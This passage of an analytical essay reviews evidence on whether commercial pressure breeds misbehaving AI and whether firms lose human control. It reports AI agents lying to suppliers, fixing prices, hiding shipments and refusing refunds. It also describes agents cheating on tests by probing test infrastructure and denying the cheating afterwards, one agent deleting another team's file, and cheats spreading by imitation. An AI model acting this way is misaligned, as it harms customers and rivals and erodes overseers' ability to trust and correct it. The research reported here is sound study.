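The most direct evidence on what commercial breeding does to AIs comes from El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*. They optimised language models to win over audiences in three simulated settings and measured what else changed:

| Setting | Gain | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
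| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

The misconduct appeared even when the researchers told the models to stay truthful. This supports Hendrycks's appendix. Humans set the goal and controlled the training, as in domestication, but still got more deception because they selected for something else. In the Price equation, a trait can spread because it correlates with success, so deception can spread even if the lies didn't cause the extra sales.

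The increases are relative, so even a large one may start from a very low level. Simulated customers who fall for a false claim also don't demand refunds, sue the company or warn others, which are the responses critics expect to keep real firms honest.

### Rival AI shopkeepers

Vending-Bench, a simulation by Andon Labs, lasts longer and lets the AI choose its own methods. Each model gets $500 and a vending machine and tries to make as much money as it can in a simulated year. In the arena version, several models run machines at the same location. The company's latest published comparison, *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), covers six solo runs for each of the three new models and four arena games between them. The balances below are averages from solo runs.

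| Model | Final balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods nobody had charged it for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but never colluded |

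Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up. Opus 5.5, for instance, multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the results were its previous distributor's prices. In another run, it quoted a discount that its supplier had refused to give, and a new supplier matched the discount.

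That lie was profitable, as the side-constraint argument predicts. Yet GPT-6 Astra earned the most without ever lying, so dishonesty isn't necessary for success. The ranking doesn't show whether lying helps, because the models also differ in ability, and GPT-6 Astra might have earned even more by lying. A better test would compare the same model's profits with and without a reliable rule against lying.

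In an earlier round, nobody enforced the rules. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its rivals and soon undercut it. According to a Ukrainian account, *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), the agreed minimum was $2.15 a bottle and Sol charged $2.14, after which Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. The models could complain to "management", which acknowledged their reports but never intervened. In the worked example, this corresponds to a detection rate of zero, at which rule-breakers keep their whole advantage.

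Successive Claude models also behaved quite differently. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, from June 2026, describes a return of deceptive negotiation tactics that Opus 4.8 had largely dropped. In other Andon Labs simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. Opus 5 then colluded in every arena game, whereas Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and always rejected it. This doesn't fit a simple evolutionary account, in which an advantageous trait should persist from one generation to the next. One developer's models gained and lost the tendency to collude within months, though lying was more persistent. The rapid change in collusion fits Boudry and Friederich's view that developers still have a strong influence.

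It is also uncertain how well such behaviour carries over to real businesses. Claude Fable 5.2 suspected that the simulation was a test and recalled details from the paper about it, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It ordered cautiously and came twelfth. An AI that suspects a test may lie more freely to suppliers it thinks are imaginary, or it may behave better because it expects to be watched.

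### How often AIs cheat, and who notices

Gray Swan, an AI security startup, measures whether an agent does the job or fakes the result, which is closer to what customers care about. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

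Cheating rates range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The seven best models all come from OpenAI and Anthropic. This is good evidence for the critics, since two of the market leaders sell the agents that cheat least. OpenAI also advertises good conduct. Its *GPT-6 Astra* calls the model the world's "most intelligent and aligned" and reports that it never went beyond its authorised target in a test where GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, had done so 48% of the time. But Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the market anyway, as did Grok 4.7, which cheated in 50.9% of runs according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

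Opus 5.5, which was in both tests, cheated in only 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs but lied to suppliers in Vending-Bench. The tests are too different to compare precisely, but the contrast is what one would expect if developers mainly remove behaviour that harms their customers. Faked work costs the customer money, while a lie that gets the customer a lower price may go unpunished or even count as good negotiating.

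Customers can also only punish cheating they notice. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models at another set of cybersecurity tasks. Under ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the apparent successes involved cheating. Earlier audits of the same benchmark had found cheating in 0.3% of all logs or 3.4% of successes. The audits covered different models, so the gap isn't an exact measure of what the earlier ones missed, but it suggests that a detection rate of 25% can't be taken for granted.

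Kouremetis also tested how well explicit side-constraints work. A strict list of prohibited behaviour, with a warning that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still cheated successfully, four cheated more than before, and some of the cheating moved from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure. So even if a company sincerely tells its AI not to break the law, the AI may mostly obey but occasionally find a less obvious way to break it.

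Catching a cheat may not stop it from spreading either. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents that could see their teammates' work. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. Most agents also copied cheats labelled as rejected, which is harder to explain as a reasonable inference about what the task allowed. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This is the retention by imitation that Hendrycks described. It also complicates Boudry and Friederich's point that sharing across lineages weakens natural selection, because here sharing spread the bad behaviour.

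### Withholding a model

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is the best real example of a developer acting as a careful breeder. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the model, planned for October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

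OpenAI kept the model from reaching customers, which in evolutionary terms cut its fitness to almost nothing, even though OpenAI operates in one of the most competitive industries in the world. The successor it released in November, GPT-6.2 Astra, has the lowest cheating rate of any model in Gray Swan's tests. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that competition forces developers to release whatever is most capable.

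Still, the decision did fairly little harm to OpenAI's business, because the company already had GPT-6 Astra on the market and needed only weeks to replace the model it withheld. A company that was losing customers to a less scrupulous rival, with no better model on the way, would find it much harder to do the same.

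## Would people lose control if AIs managed the firms?

Shareholders of large companies rarely run them. They elect a board, which hires a chief executive and can dismiss that person if the results are poor. An AI manager could fit into the same arrangement. If it obeyed the owners and the board could replace it at any time, people would still be in control, even though they had handed over a lot of the work.

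Hendrycks argues that people will keep the power to dismiss AIs but will be unable to use it in practice. Hendrycks and colleagues list mass unemployment and dependence on AI systems as possible results of a corporate AI race. People who no longer do the work lose the skills for it, and AIs become part of so many systems that switching them off would be too disruptive.

Suppose an AI manager earns a firm 20 a year more than human managers would, and going back to human managers would cost 100 in hiring and retraining (the numbers are invented). Over ten years, going back would cost the owners 300 in total, so they would put up with an AI that wasted or diverted up to 30 a year. If the skills had become so rare that hiring and retraining cost 400, they would put up with up to 60 a year.

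But instead of going back to human managers, the owners can replace one AI with another, just as a firm that can't generate its own electricity can still change supplier. Competition between AI developers, which does much damage elsewhere in the scenario, helps the owners here. They lose control by depending on AI only if they can't tell a good AI manager from a bad one, or if all the AIs on offer have the same faults, as the AI shopkeeper and its AI boss did in Anthropic's office shop.

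### What the board gets to hear

Owners judge managers largely through the board, and AI may weaken boards well before an AI manages anything. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2026) models a human chief executive who finds possible deals and can correctly assess half of them alone. She can ask the board for help with the rest, but asking suggests that she isn't very able, which makes her more likely to be dismissed.

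An AI gives the CEO advice that is private and almost free. If it can solve half the problems she can't solve herself, only a quarter of deals still need the board's help, and the board learns less about the company and about her. To get her to share information again, the shareholders choose a friendlier board, which monitors her less and dismisses her less often. The shareholders also pay her less, so she gains nothing from the extra job security.

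Ferreira and Li find that AI lowers the firm's value when it solves problems in the chief executive's place, but raises it when it improves the chief executive's own skills. Monitoring by directors weakens in both cases. Directors can restore some of it by using AI themselves, but to restore it completely, AI would have to help them much more than it helps chief executives.

This is a theoretical result, and it assumes a human must do the chief executive's job. It may not apply to an AI manager, because the chief executive in the model keeps quiet for fear of dismissal, and an AI might not have that fear. A board could also make an AI record every decision, which few human managers would tolerate. The records would help only if the AI kept them honestly and the directors had time to read them.

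### Does owning the capital help?

AI researcher Beren Millidge doubts that ownership would protect people for long. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Millidge, 2024) compares future shareholders with the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, so they seemed ideally placed to own the factories and railways too. Within 100 to 200 years they had become minor players, often without violence.

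One reason is that the growth came from new kinds of capital, and nobody could buy a share of every new firm in advance. Founders and managers also knew more than investors about what a new business was worth, so they kept some of the gains. Even if the original owners kept 99% of their share in each round of growth, that share would halve in 69 rounds. Millidge thinks incumbents in real economies probably capture less than half of new value. If they kept half their share each time, they would have an eighth of it left after three rounds.

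The comparison with the aristocrats is imperfect because they lost their position to other people. Human owners as a group could lose out to AIs only if AIs could build up wealth of their own, and current AIs own nothing. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises an opposite forecast, in which everyone has equally good AI investment advisers and so earns the same rate of return. The distribution of wealth would then stay as it is today, which would be bad for the poor, but people would still own the economy.

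Millidge's last reason applies even if AIs own nothing. Investors spread their money over many companies and understand little of what happens inside each one, while managers concentrate on a single company. AI managers would increase this imbalance because they would be faster and better informed, and might coordinate better with one another. People could therefore lose any practical chance of regaining control while they still owned nearly everything. Shareholders would then be in control only nominally, like the chief executive in the TIME story.

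Millidge expects the change to take decades or even centuries and thinks most people could be far richer than today. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* accepted most of this but denied that a peaceful loss of power would necessarily be bad.

### Gradual disempowerment

So far the question has been whether owners can control their AIs. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, ask why economies, cultures and states serve people in the first place. Part of the answer is that people vote, strike and choose what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues give more weight to something less visible, which is that these institutions can't function without people:

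- **The economy.** Household spending is around 70% of US GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. Firms need people both as customers and as staff.
- **Culture.** An ideology needs living followers. One that ruins the communities that believe in it tends to disappear with them, which limits the harm it can do.
- **The state.** Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator has to worry that the police might refuse an order.

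AI could remove a government's need for its citizens' taxes and work. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states funded by oil revenue, which can ignore their citizens more easily because they don't depend on taxing them. A government funded by taxes from AI companies, with AIs as officials and police, would depend on its citizens even less.

One institution might correct another's failure, for example if voters made the state protect workers, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between institutions can do harm as easily as good. The tobacco industry spent decades using its profits to sway both governments and public opinion. A correction can also move the problem to another institution. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people get their money back but depend on a government that no longer depends on them.

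In the milder outcome, people are prosperous but have little say in what the economy does. In the worse one, AIs outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities, and humanity may die out.

The argument overlaps with Hendrycks's, since Kulveit and colleagues also expect firms with strict human oversight to lose to firms without it. But the two differ in important ways:

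| | AI CEO scenario | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| What drives it | Rival firms delegate decisions to keep up | AIs replace people on whom institutions used to depend |
| Must the AIs be selfish? | Not for the handover, but selfish AIs extract more control | No |
| Role of the state | A possible source of rescue, or a competitor in its own right | One of the institutions that stops serving people |
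| End state | Leaders in name only, and a society that can't do without AIs | People without influence, whether rich or destitute |

Gradual disempowerment can proceed even if every AI manager is perfectly obedient. Suppose shareholders want profit and their AI managers pursue it lawfully. Each manager replaces staff with cheaper AIs, so households have less to spend and firms sell more to one another. Shareholders also instruct some of the managers to lobby for lower taxes, and they do. Most people now matter less to both firms and the government.

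Gradual disempowerment would work just as well if top executives were the only people to keep their jobs, which is what Andon Labs' co-founder expects. Evidence that firms keep human leaders is therefore a good objection to the AI CEO scenario but not to gradual disempowerment.

The shareholders in this example still get what they want, though. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales asks under what conditions AIs gaining power would mean humans losing it. If a few thousand owners direct obedient AIs, most people have lost influence to those owners, not to the AIs. Kulveit and colleagues think much of the power would pass to the AIs, because the AIs' work would be too fast, extensive and complex for anyone to oversee. Their argument needs this step, which closely resembles the speed loop, to show that even the few people in charge would lose control.

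There is little direct evidence so far. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude for signs that the AI might distort users' beliefs, or make moral judgements and personal decisions for them. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But users rated conversations with moderate or severe risks more highly than average. Among conversations with user feedback, such risks seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the study couldn't establish why. The results suggest that some people like handing personal decisions to an AI even without competitive pressure, but they don't show whether the same thing is happening in firms.

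### Companies that AIs run and humans own

Some legal scholars want to make room for AI-run companies instead of preventing them. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. Each A-corp would have a digital certificate, and no AI could sign a contract or spend money for the company without it. The owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass on limited permissions to other AIs, such as authority to commit the company to at most $10,000. Anyone dealing with an AI could check its authority in a public registry, and investigators could trace each action to a human owner.

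Arbel and colleagues also respond to the worry about disempowerment. They argue that the returns from automation have to go somewhere, and that governments can tax A-corps and redistribute the money. People could still vote to keep AIs out of critical sectors, or to let A-corps grow only after they had proved trustworthy.

A registry would help, because nobody can dismiss or sue an AI they can't identify. But the rest of the reply assumes that governments will keep answering to voters, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

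The proposal could weaken owners too. Arbel and colleagues expect an A-corp's goals to match those of its top AI managers, because badly organised A-corps would go bankrupt. They add in a footnote that an owner might let a successful AI use some of the company's assets for its own goals, as a kind of salary. That would give AIs the independent wealth that Millidge's argument depends on. The owner could still take out the money and close the company, but might not want to if it was doing well.

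### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios treat people as onlookers, with plenty of feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process. People have fought back before. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811–1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Jedlička also expects the United States, the European Union and China to take different paths, which makes a global, permanent loss of control less likely.

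This objection counts strongly against any prediction of a smooth decline, but less against the mechanism. Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of the machine-breaking was often short-lived. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and AI may remove that need. Resistance is therefore likely to achieve most while AIs still can't do the whole job. Jedlička's discussion of lock-in, where investments and routines make early choices hard to reverse, supports the same conclusion. Lock-in could protect good rules that governments adopt early, but it could equally entrench AI management.

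Politicians have begun to respond. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) describes state legislatures considering many AI bills while Congress does little. Many of the new laws protect children or consumers and don't affect who runs companies, but a few bills would.

### Laws that require a human

Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires directors to be natural persons (human beings), as Arbel and colleagues note. So an AI can't sit on a Delaware company's board, although human directors may rely heavily on one. Wyoming and Tennessee are more permissive towards decentralised autonomous organisations, whose members can leave some governance to software.

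Several state bills would go further than Delaware:

- **Ohio.** The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* would declare AIs nonsentient and deny them legal personhood. The text from the Ohio General Assembly also bars them from serving as officers, directors or managers. The Ohio House of Representatives lists three committee hearings in October and November 2025 but no vote. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the legislature's term ends in December 2026.
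- **Missouri.** A bill in the Missouri House of Representatives proposed nearly the same ban in 2025, and another Missouri House of Representatives bill repeated it in 2026.
- **Kentucky.** A legislator announced a bill in September 2026 to confirm that an AI is not a person and can't shield anyone from criminal liability, according to James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.
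- **California.** The legislature passed a bill that would stop employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. If an employer relied mainly on such a system, a human would have to corroborate its output. The bill was awaiting the governor's decision in mid-September, as Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) report in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*.

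Requiring a person's signature may preserve control in name only. If a manager had to approve 200 AI decisions in an eight-hour day, each would get less than two and a half minutes. More time wouldn't help much if everything the manager knew about a decision came from the AI that had made it. People approved the dismissal that Andon Labs' AI shopkeeper recommended, but a signature alone doesn't show whether the reviewer investigated for a week or just clicked a button. It would be more informative to know how often reviewers refuse and whether the firm can cope when they do.

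Signatures can still help assign blame. Thad Claggett, who sponsored the Ohio bill, told News From The States that courts must be able to find that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind". A director who may have to answer in court has good reason to slow down and check what they are signing.

Outsiders can see very little of this from what companies publish. For *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched the public documents of 200 large companies for acknowledgements of 24 AI risks. Only four of the 100 largest acknowledged "loss of human agency", which includes delegating key decisions to AIs but also people feeling disempowered or losing mental abilities. Among the largest 1,000 companies, an estimated 0.4% acknowledge it.

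These figures don't show how many companies have lost control. A firm may manage the risk well without publishing anything about it, and a firm whose managers no longer understand its AIs may not realise there is anything to report. Kulveit and colleagues suggest more direct measures, such as the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AIs and the amount of money AIs spend unsupervised.

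### The 2023 remedies

Hendrycks and colleagues propose safety regulation, international coordination and public control of general-purpose AIs. Regulation could work well against the collective action problem. In the earlier example of two rivals, a firm that drops the checks raises its earnings from 10 to 14 if its rival keeps them, and from 4 to 7 if its rival drops them too. Suppose regulators catch one in ten of the firms that drop the checks and fine it 50, an average cost of 5. A firm that drops the checks then earns an average of 9 instead of 10 in the first case and 2 instead of 4 in the second, so each firm does better by keeping them.

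The fine has to apply to both firms. If the rival is abroad and doesn't pay it, the firm at home keeps its checks and earns 4 while its rival earns 14. This is why Hendrycks and colleagues also want international coordination. The problem exists within the United States too. Levy reports that governors acknowledge the federal government can do more than they can.

Hendrycks and Millidge both support rules that keep humans in charge of key decisions. Millidge favours requiring a human in the loop, or at least systems that people can audit and control, and thinks firms have little economic reason to want fully independent AIs anyway. To prevent the loss of skills, such a rule would have to make firms keep enough people who could do the work themselves, not just approve it. This would be expensive, but it would put no firm at a disadvantage if all of them had to do it.

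Public control is the most doubtful of these remedies. It would weaken the commercial pressure that drives the AI CEO scenario, and a government that owned the most capable AIs could refuse to let them run companies. But that government would also have income and labour that didn't depend on its citizens, which is what Kulveit and colleagues fear most in a state.
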